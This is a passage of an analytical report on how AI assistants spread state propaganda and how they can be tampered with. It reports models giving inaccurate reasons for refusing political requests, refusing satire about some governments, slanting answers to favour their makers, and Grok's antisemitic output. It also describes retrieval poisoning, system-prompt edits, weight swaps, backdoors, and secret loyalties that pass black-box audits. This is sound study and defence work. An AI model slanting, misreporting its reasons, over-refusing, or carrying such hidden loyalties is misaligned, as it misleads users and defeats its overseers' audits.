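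Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but didn't test Russian. The two findings are consistent if the cause is the amount of state material in a language. Russia has published in Russian for decades through state broadcasters, ministries and friendly websites, and an assistant that searches in Russian finds that material. State material also influences what models learn in training, as the experiments on Chinese state media suggested.

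Assistants differ in how often they cite hostile-state sources, even when the same sources are available to them. In Russian-language answers about Latvia, Gemini cited such sources 57.5 percent of the time and Claude 41.4 percent, compared with 20 percent for Google's AI Overviews and 16.8 percent for OpenAI's search. Gemini and AI Overviews are both Google products, so rates can differ widely even within one company.

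### Differences between products and versions

NPR's result is the most encouraging for chatbots, which debunked about three-quarters of the false claims. They left claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while AI search summaries did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most claims, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context. The test used only 30 questions, all in English, so the ranking of products is less certain than the general gap between chatbots and summaries.

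Tests run through a developer interface (API) may not reflect what users see on the public chat pages. When Siskind repeated neutral questions through the API, citations of Pravda fell to about a fifth of the rate on the chat pages. OpenAI made a similar objection to the Demos study, according to Nilsson-Julien, because the model Demos tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, was available only to developers and has since been retired. But the objection doesn't show that Demos's rate was too high, because in Siskind's tests the API cited less propaganda than the chat pages did.

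Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In a separate series of NewsGuard audits, chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over the same year, refusals to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Among answered questions, the 2024 rate was 26 percent (18/69), so the drop in refusals accounts for nearly half of the rise. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also attributes the rise to chatbots gaining access to the web.

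Refusals can also raise a chatbot's failure rate. NewsGuard reported in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Western ones. The Chinese chatbots did worse mainly because they often declined to answer, which leaves a user uninformed but doesn't repeat the falsehood.

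### Successful grooming or a shortage of good pages

Chatbots can give false answers that nobody planted. In October 2026 the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections, and 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). That is close to Demos's 16.6 percent, although apparently nobody had tried to corrupt the answers about voting. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but they show why an audit of propaganda needs a control. Researchers could, for example, ask leading questions about invented falsehoods that no propagandist has published. NewsGuard, NPR and Alyukov's team didn't do this.

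Chatbots repeated a falsehood in about 151 of NewsGuard's 450 test answers, or 33 percent. NewsGuard took this as confirmation that the Pravda network had "infected" Western chatbots, but its figures support a narrower conclusion. Only 56 answers linked to the network, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 answers repeated a falsehood without a Pravda link. Two of the ten chatbots never cited sources. The claims in the answers without a Pravda link could have come from RT or social media.

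Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. They reason that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would have appeared in answers to many kinds of question, but they appeared only where reputable coverage was missing. The network also translates whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whereas a group trying to exploit data voids would presumably concentrate on neglected subjects. On this view, a user is unlikely to see the propaganda without asking a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. They also warn that exaggerating the threat lowers trust in reliable media and helps propagandists justify their budgets.

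That argument is persuasive against the idea that the network has changed models' answers in general, but it is weaker against retrieval poisoning. Someone who floods the web should expect to succeed first where there are no competing sources, so partly successful grooming would produce the same pattern that Alyukov's team found. Their sample is also small, with 416 answers to only 13 questions on one day in April 2025. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular data voids.

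For invented events, the two explanations are nearly the same, because whoever invents the story creates the data void and fills it at the same time. This happened with the rabies hoax. It happened again on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, when a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video as linked to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

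The Demos study tried to establish from the design of the Russian front organisation's pages whether it was targeting AI assistants. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 98 percent of the pages examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text, and that the writing was dense with statistics, rarely hedged and full of fabricated sources. The flyingpenguin post points out that a standard plugin for WordPress, common software for building websites, adds the permission by default. The same setting appears on Demos's own page about the report and on the Euronews article that announced it. Confident prose and invented sources would also be expected in propaganda written for people. The organisation may still have been targeting assistants, but the page settings can't be used to tell such an attack from an ordinary website.

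Another criticism in the post is that Demos never established whether the models had retrieved the false claims or remembered them from training. Miller counted 437 different links in the answers, which is fairly good evidence that retrieval played a part. Even if the criticism of intent is right, the 16.6 percent still measures how the models handled these claims.

The Latvian study is the best evidence so far on whether grooming worked, and the NATO centre changed its explanation of the results during the study. In September 2026 its director, Jānis Sārts, said that deliberate poisoning of language models around the election was the most likely explanation, according to bb.lv's *При запросах о выборах в Латвии ИИ на русском чаще опирается на* (2026). Staff had found Russian influence in about 40 percent of Russian-language answers, and a test in one other country had found nothing similar.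 The final report in November, based on far more data, attributed the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources. The share of answers citing hostile states hadn't risen as the election approached, and the Swedish comparison showed that the problem wasn't unique to Latvia.

A campaign aimed at the vote would probably have caused such a rise. The lack of one is weaker evidence against an effect from pages published years earlier, because that effect could have been steady. But the Pravda network has been publishing since 2022, and it supplied only 44 of the 4,531 citations of hostile sources, or 1 percent. Maristany de las Casas had also found only two Pravda links in 300 answers. The assistants mostly cited openly Russian sources, such as the foreign ministry, the state news outlet Sputnik and Ruwiki, an online encyclopedia.

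The Latvian results don't fit the data-void explanation well either. Hostile-state sources appeared most often in answers on well-documented subjects, including 54.3 percent of answers about history, language and minorities. An assistant can still find little coverage of such a subject if the coverage is in another language or the assistant can't access it. Siskind cites a finding that 71 percent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles, while state media are generally free. That may explain part of the problem, although Siskind didn't test whether opening those sites would change the citations.

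Removing the suspected pages and comparing the answers is more informative than counting links. GDI tested Claude with and without a list of 191 excluded sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result suggests that the claims had also reached Claude by other routes. If so, accurate reporting and fact-checks on neglected subjects may help more than longer blocklists.

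### Half a million answers a month

None of these rates gives the number of people exposed. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that users in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine every month. For each country, the calculation is roughly

people who use chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of news interest × prompts per visit × share of answers influenced by Russia.

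The researchers calculated the number of users from a Reuters Institute survey and each country's population, and assumed one visit per person per month. They estimated interest in Ukraine from Google Trends, which compares how often people search for different topics. They took the number of prompts per visit from a study of chatbot use on any subject. For the last factor, they used the 18 percent from Maristany de las Casas's audit.

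The assumption of one visit a month is almost certainly too low. The German figure of 126,710 influenced answers implies about 704,000 answers on Ukraine a month. The project estimates that about 4 percent of Germans, or roughly 3.3 million people, use chatbots for news, so each would get one answer about Ukraine every five months. On the other hand, the calculation may overcount users because it applies a survey of adults to whole populations, including children.

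The Google Trends step could be wrong in either direction. In the project's illustration, the football World Cup scores 100 and Donald Trump 50, so Trump gets 50/150, or a third, of the interest. If the researchers added another topic that also scored 100, Trump's share would fall to 50/250, or a fifth, even though searches for Trump hadn't changed. The result therefore depends on which topics they chose to compare. People may also ask chatbots about different things than they search for on Google.

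The 18 percent is the most misleading factor. It counts any answer that cites a Russian state-attributed source, including an accurate answer that quotes the Kremlin's position. It also averages neutral questions with biased and malicious ones in equal numbers, and real users probably ask more neutral ones. Changing these assumptions one at a time, or together where stated, gives very different totals:

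| Assumption | Answers a month in the EU |
|---|---|
| As published | 504,060 |
| One visit a week instead of one a month | About 2.2 million |
| Neutral questions only, so 11 percent instead of 18 | About 308,000 |
| Weekly visits and neutral questions | About 1.3 million |
| Only answers linking to the Pravda network, at most 2 in 300 | At most about 19,000 |

The last figure is based on two links and could easily be several times too low or too high, but it is the closest to what the project set out to measure, exposure to "groomed" answers. It would be reasonable to estimate that one or two million answers cite some Russian state source, but not that Russia influenced all of them. The project describes its total as a conservative baseline, which is true of the number of visits but not of the share of answers.

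Many of these users would also have seen Russian state sources without AI. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as ordinary search results. In one exception, Claude cited Pravda when Siskind asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, although Pravda didn't appear in the first 100 Google results for the same question. But if NPR's comparison holds more widely, people who switch from search links to a chatbot may see fewer unchallenged falsehoods than before, while those who read only the summary above the links may see more.

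## Altering the assistant itself

The agents who invented the border region's vote wouldn't need several hundred web pages if they had someone inside an AI company. That person could add one sentence to the assistant's system prompt saying that the vote took place. A person with that access doesn't have to get past crawlers, filters or search rankings, and can choose which answers to change. But few people have such access, and a change inside one company usually affects only its own products and those that other firms have built on its models.

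### Four ways to change an assistant from within

The fastest way to alter an assistant is to edit its system prompt, and reversing an edit is just as quick. An edit can supply a false claim, set a tone or list sources for the assistant to ignore. Many companies keep their prompts private, but users can sometimes get an assistant to repeat its prompt, so a blunt instruction may not stay secret for long.

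A change to post-training takes longer and leaves less for users to find. An engineer could add examples in which the assistant gives the false turnout figure, or an executive could change the standard by which raters judge political answers. Training then builds the slant into the weights. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suspect that companies check post-training data less strictly than web text, because they expect attackers to come from outside. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them.

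The third way is to tamper with the stored weights. Anyone who can write to the company's servers could replace the weight files with a version trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such a "model swap" than about setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Random damage makes the model measurably worse, and developers routinely record how well it performs during training. A precise edit might not reduce performance.

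In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model (one whose weights anyone can download), to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon while leaving most other answers unchanged. It then uploaded the result to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name almost identical to the original developer's. An attacker can circulate an altered open model this way without access to any company, but the attack works only if other people download that copy and build on it. Mithril intended its demonstration as a warning, and apparently no attacker has yet misled large numbers of people this way.

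| What changes | Who can change it | When it takes effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Employees with access, intruders using their passwords, owners | Within minutes | The answers, and the prompt if the company publishes it or users extract it |
| Post-training | Engineers, suppliers of examples, raters, executives | With the next model release, usually weeks or months later | Only the answers |
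| Stored weights | The few people who can write to the servers, or intruders | When the servers load the new files | Only the answers |
| A copy of an open model | Anyone | When others download the copy and use it | The answers and the files, which they can compare with the original |

### What happened to Grok

The best-documented changes are to the system prompt of Grok, because xAI acknowledged several of them in 2025. In February, an instruction led Grok to suppress sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. In a post quoted by the independent AI researcher Simon Willison, Babuschkin added that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was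 asking Grok to do. That openness presumably helped users find the instruction.

The second change came on May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI blames an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, Musk's social network. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok brought up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. For example, a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

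Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the strange replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, have staff monitor Grok around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company also blamed the May change for a later answer in which Grok doubted that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews.

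Users noticed so quickly because the edit was clumsy and affected answers even to questions unrelated to South Africa, such as ones about baseball. Grok's replies on X are also public, so people could compare them, whereas most conversations with assistants are private. The incident is therefore good evidence of how fast a prompt edit reaches users, but not of how fast they would notice a careful one.

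Two changes to Grok overlapped in July 2025. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI openly updated Grok's published prompt. According to PolitiFact, the new lines instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Then, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to other code brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. In its first statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping identify problems quickly.

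xAI later ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible, and blamed three of the old ones. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. By xAI's account, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

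Willison found that the line about offending people, which xAI blamed in July, had never appeared in the prompt repository the company had promised as a safeguard in May. Outsiders had been looking at the wrong lines. On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that users were blaming the published instruction about media bias. Willison also suspected the published lines at first, and xAI deleted one of them that day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Without the full prompt, nobody outside the company can check its final explanation.

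The prompt may not fully explain Grok's behavior. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who pointed out that a small edit to the prompt doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. If it had that effect on Grok, xAI must have trained the underlying model less cautiously.

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched a chatbot on America.gov to help people find federal information. At first it contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. By the next day it had stopped answering some political questions, although it still debunked other claims by Trump, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). This case is harder to classify because officials may have ordered the change, or the operators may have decided that a service for finding government forms shouldn't discuss elections. Either way,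 users who asked on the second day couldn't tell that the answer had changed.

### Whether bias is the least worrying kind of tampering

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They arrange subversion on a scale of increasing sophistication:

- Systematic ideological bias is a consistent political slant, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party.
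- A basic backdoor might make a coding assistant insert security flaws only when it detects that it is working for the US government.
- A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. The model itself works out how to advance the attacker's interests in many different situations, and hides what it is doing.

They consider secret loyalties the gravest danger in the long run, though they thought models at the time of writing lacked the intelligence, awareness and independence to act on them. They rank bias as the least worrying because it shows up consistently, so a tester who asks enough questions about politically sensitive topics will find it, whereas a backdoor can stay dormant throughout a test. They think a lack of staff and purchasing rules is the main thing stopping governments from running such tests.

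That ranking makes sense for national security, which is their subject, because one hidden flaw in a military system can be disastrous even if it is triggered only once. But someone who wants to change public opinion needs the slanted answer to reach many ordinary people. A backdoor that waits for a rare phrase would reach almost none of them, and the attacker doesn't need a model that can scheme. Plain bias is the most direct tool. A backdoor would be useful mainly if its trigger were common, such as a question in a particular language. It would then work as a bias that only some users would encounter.

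Bias is also easy to detect only when it is broad. Suppose a slant affects one subject out of 10,000 that people ask about. An auditor who tests 300 subjects chosen at random has a probability of

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

of including the right one, and would have to test about 30,000 (repeats allowed) for a 95 percent chance. Real auditors do better than this because they concentrate on likely targets, such as major wars and national elections. A small border region might not be on their list.

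Even after a slant is detected, a company can defend the slanted answers as accurate, whereas nobody would defend a trigger that makes a model write insecure code. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that developers struggle to trace a bias to particular training examples, that post-training can suppress open bias while subtle patterns remain, and that people disagree about what "neutral" means. These problems matter more for public belief than for military software. When the aim is to influence public belief, a mild slant on a few subjects should rank much higher on the scale than crude propaganda on every subject, which users would soon notice.

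### How assistants describe their makers' scandals

A mild slant of this kind already exists. For *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and questioned 21 models, three from each company, about them. The questions took 25 forms, such as whether the article was correct or how it reflected on the company. Other AI models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was, without knowing which model had written it.

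Some models are more lenient about everything, and some scandals are worse than others, so comparing raw scores would have been misleading. The researchers therefore tested whether, for example, Grok models were more lenient toward xAI than other companies' models were when discussing the same stories, and also more lenient toward xAI than toward other companies. They expressed the result as a partiality score, where 0 means equal treatment and 1 would mean that a model always gave its maker the best possible score and everyone else the worst.

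| Company | Partiality | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. xAI's score corresponds to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A user reading one answer could not detect a difference of that size, so the researchers needed thousands of answers to find it. In one of the most extreme examples, a user who had read that Grok consulted Musk's posts before answering asked how to change their dealings with xAI. Grok 4.3 advised no change and counted the company's quick response in its favour.

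At all four companies whose models showed a significant slant, the newest model was the least slanted. This may be real progress, a coincidence, or a sign that newer models are better at recognising a test. The study had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so those two results are less likely to hold for other stories. A company also has an obvious interest in how its own scandals are treated, so the results don't show that these models slant their answers about wars or medicines.

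### Refusing to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether governments that punish criticism at home also escape it in AI answers. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions and is funded by a trust that Meta set up. In March 2026 its researchers sent political requests to ten models from six companies. Half of the requests concerned Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other half concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

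When the researchers asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused on average 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of those about the others. The requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. The rates varied widely by model. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of requests about restrictive countries and 16 percent of those about the others, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent and 1 percent. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both groups, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

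The models' stated reasons were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five requested flyers against President Trump but refused all five against China's president, Xi Jinping, sometimes citing a rule against targeting any political leader. Users who believed that explanation would have thought the model treated all leaders the same way.

This result is only indirect evidence about beliefs, because declining to write a flyer withholds help but doesn't tell anyone a falsehood. The board's opinion questions give more direct evidence, and the answers to most of them don't favour repressive governments. When models gave a view, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the freer countries. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join protests in the restrictive countries, but 57 percent of those answers mentioned risk, which may be sensible advice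 rather than sympathy for the regime.

DeepSeek's models were the clear exception. DeepSeek-V3 favoured China's leaders and institutions in all 60 of its answers to opinion questions about them. The older DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84 percent of its 56 answers about China, but in only 2 percent of its answers about Turkey.

Governments that worry about bias in AI assistants can also introduce it. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). An agency that can punish a company for bias has some power over what the company treats as neutral. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to test the models it buys for ideological bias, but warn that these tests can easily become politicised.

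A US federal appeals court has accepted that a developer's power over its own model can be a security risk. On September 25, 2026, it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling concerns what a developer could do and isn't evidence that Anthropic had secretly altered a model.

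### Telling intended slant from accidents

A slanted answer affects its reader the same way whether or not anyone planned it. The cause still matters to whoever has to fix the slant, and the slant counts as a compromise only if it is deliberate and hidden.

Grok 4, released in July 2025, shows how an owner's views can get into an assistant's answers without anyone ordering it. Willison found that when users asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own as an AI, but that it was an xAI product, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. If this explanation is right, nobody had tampered with Grok. But while the behaviour lasted, Musk could have changed some of its answers just by posting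 on X.

Finke and Casper consider three explanations for the partiality they measured, but their experiment can't distinguish them. A company may have trained its models to protect its reputation. It may have caused the slant by accident, for example by training on employees' writing, which tends to be kind to the employer. Or the model may have developed the habit itself, because it knows who made it and protecting its maker's reputation helps it survive. As possible evidence of intent, they cite the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude's training, in which Anthropic asks Claude to be cautious about harming the company's reputation. That evidence is weak, because the request concerns harm caused by Claude's own actions, and in the same document Anthropic tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users.

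The Oversight Board couldn't identify causes either, but it suggests that weak, patchy tendencies may come from training data, while consistent ones more likely come from post-training. DeepSeek-V3's 60 favourable answers out of 60 fit the second description, and a Chinese developer has an obvious motive, since regulations in China require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The results for Taiwan fit the first description. Taiwan protects free speech, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, above every other free country in the test. Perhaps some models had learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject despite its legal protections.

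Consistency is only a clue that a slant was deliberate, though, because companies can produce a very consistent slant by accident in post-training. A cautious insider could also plant a patchy one. Documents such as instructions to raters, records of who changed a prompt and letters from governments would be much better evidence of intent than any number of the assistant's answers.

### Finding and preventing hidden changes

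Outsiders can question an assistant and examine its answers, as Finke and Casper and the Oversight Board did. Such tests work without a company's cooperation and catch broad slants well. But the Oversight Board reached the models through a developer interface and supplied its own short system prompt, so it couldn't have detected a change to a consumer product's prompt. To catch an edit like those made to Grok, auditors have to test the product that the public uses.

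They also have to test it repeatedly. A company or an outside group could ask the same few thousand questions every hour and look for sudden shifts. This avoids most of the argument about neutrality, because the test measures change rather than bias. It would probably have caught the May edit to Grok within an hour or two. It wouldn't catch a slant that was present from the start or one that an owner introduced gradually.

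More secretive alterations are harder to detect from outside. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that models with narrow secret loyalties could pass black-box tests, although checks of the training data caught poisoned examples.

According to Banerjee and Aarne, inspecting the weights can reveal some backdoors that questioning the assistant misses, but it can't reveal a false belief that has no trigger. The inspector needs access that companies rarely give to outsiders, and inspection is expensive for models with hundreds of billions of weights.

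Access controls are meant to prevent the change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people approve any new model before the public can use it, and that someone independent check that it is the approved version. The same rule would suit system prompts. It might have stopped the February edit to Grok, which one employee made without asking anyone. xAI had a review process by May, but somebody got around it. In July the harmful text came in with an update to other code, so a reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt would have missed it. Companies would need to review the complete text that the software assembles and sends to the model.

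Two-person approval offers little protection against a chief executive. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, senior leaders can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence the people who review them. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work with the data and weights every day without attracting attention.

Logs help with both groups if the company keeps them in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. They should record each edit to the data, weights and prompt, along with who approved it. A log can't stop an edit, but it makes denial difficult and gives investigators the exact time and text. It protects the public from an owner only if someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a court, has the right to read it.

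Developers can sign their models to defend against swapped or doctored weights. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the whole file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret digital key, so anyone can confirm who published it. A company can regularly check the model on its servers against the signed version. People who download an open model can do the same, which would expose a copy like Mithril's if the original developer had signed its model. This check doesn't work during training, because the weights change constantly.

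A signature confirms only that a model is the one the developer approved. It doesn't cover the system prompt, and an owner who wants a slanted model can sign one. The original developer's signature also can't verify the many legitimate adaptations of open models that other firms publish. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original, so a mismatch isn't suspicious.

Publishing the system prompt benefits ordinary users more directly than any other measure. xAI maintains a public repository of the prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X, and in July 2025 reporters could read the new line about the media there. The missing instructions showed the weakness of the repository, which xAI was updating by hand. Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Users would still have to trust that the software copies everything, unless an outside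 auditor could check.

*How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, welcomes xAI's publication of its prompts but argues that focusing on prompts instead of training data will change a model's style more than its substance. It adds that engineers can't foresee how an instruction will work with every possible question, and recommends separate programs to screen questions and answers. Such programs work better on hate speech than on plausible falsehoods, which they can recognise only if they have better information than the assistant.

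The Oversight Board's proposals address government pressure, which none of the technical measures can reveal. The Board wants companies to publish government requests to change a model's output and explain how they responded. It also wants assistants to tell users when a law, company policy or informal pressure affects an answer, and to name the country concerned. Search engines and social networks already publish some figures on government demands to remove content. A company under secret orders couldn't disclose everything, but with regular publication, people could at least notice if the reports suddenly stopped.

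## How far a slanted assistant changes beliefs

Audits measure what assistants tell people. To measure the effect on beliefs, researchers ask people for their views, have them talk to an AI model, and ask again. In most of these experiments, people moved noticeably towards the model's position. Where researchers followed up weeks or months later, much of the shift had faded.

### Four ways an answer can mislead

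An assistant could mislead the student who asks about the border region in four ways:

- It can make a false statement, such as giving the invented turnout figure.
- It can use selective truths. It might report accurately that many inhabitants speak the occupying country's language and that some welcomed its soldiers, which makes a vote to join seem likely.
- It can leave something out. A history of the region that never mentions the invasion may not contain a single false sentence.
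- It can argue openly that the region belongs to the occupying country, in which case the student can at least see that it is taking a side.

Researchers have tested open argument far more than other ways of slanting answers. Several experiments included false statements and a few tested selective truths, but hardly any measured omission separately. This is a serious gap because an omission contains no false statement for a fact-checker to flag. David Rand, who helped run several of the experiments below, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments made of accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

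### How much a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiment. British adults rated their agreement with a statement about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 models for nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Americans exchanged a few messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers ran similar experiments during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

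In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. The researchers' automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models, ordinary people, champion debaters and professional fundraisers could persuade strangers by text.

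The fifth experiment comes closest to a compromised assistant, because nobody told the participants that the model might be slanted. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of an older OpenAI model. The participants used it to learn about obscure political topics and to divide a city budget.

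| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Immediate effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | People who had no persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100 for four leading models | 36 to 42 percent of it left after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Over 2,300 | Preference before the chat, with models arguing for either side | About 2.9 points out of 100 | About 34 percent left after 41 days |
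| Costello and colleagues, first experiment | 1,092 | Belief before the chat, with models arguing for either side | Up 13.6 points or down 12.1 out of 100 | Not measured for false beliefs, which the researchers corrected at once |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 in four experiments | People who had a neutral chat with ChatGPT | AI 12.9 points out of 100, human persuaders 7.3 | 1.9 and 0.4 points after 5 to 10 months |
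| Fisher and colleagues | 299 | People who used a neutral model | Up to 6.6 percent of the budget moved to or from one service | Not measured |

American voters shifted the least, probably because most already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. Lin and colleagues found shifts of about 10 points in Canada and Poland. An attacker would presumably change beliefs even more on subjects about which people have no opinion yet, and Costello's team chose theories that people were unsure about.

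AI's advantage over people came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. In the 2026 contest, the models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to human length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it. AI also drew larger donations. People who could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity gave 7 pence more after talking to a professional fundraiser than after a neutral chat, and 21 pence more after talking to an AI.

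Most people who ask an assistant a question don't want a debate, so the effect of a single answer matters more for a large attack than the effect of a conversation. In the 2025 experiment, conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found even less difference, with neither interactive messages nor ones tailored to the reader clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

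Tailoring also mattered little in the 2025 experiment, where giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. An attacker could apparently get most of the effect by giving everyone the same information-rich answer, without the tailored conversations that the DeepMind researchers feared.

### Whether persuasion needs lies

The most persuasive models in the 2025 experiment were often the least accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The researchers estimated that a model built for maximum persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

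The false claims seem to have been a by-product. Telling a model to make up information produced more falsehoods but no more persuasion. Lin and colleagues also found that inaccuracy didn't predict persuasion. Forbidding the model to use facts and evidence, however, cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. People seem to respond to the number of apparent facts without being able to judge whether they are true. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied.

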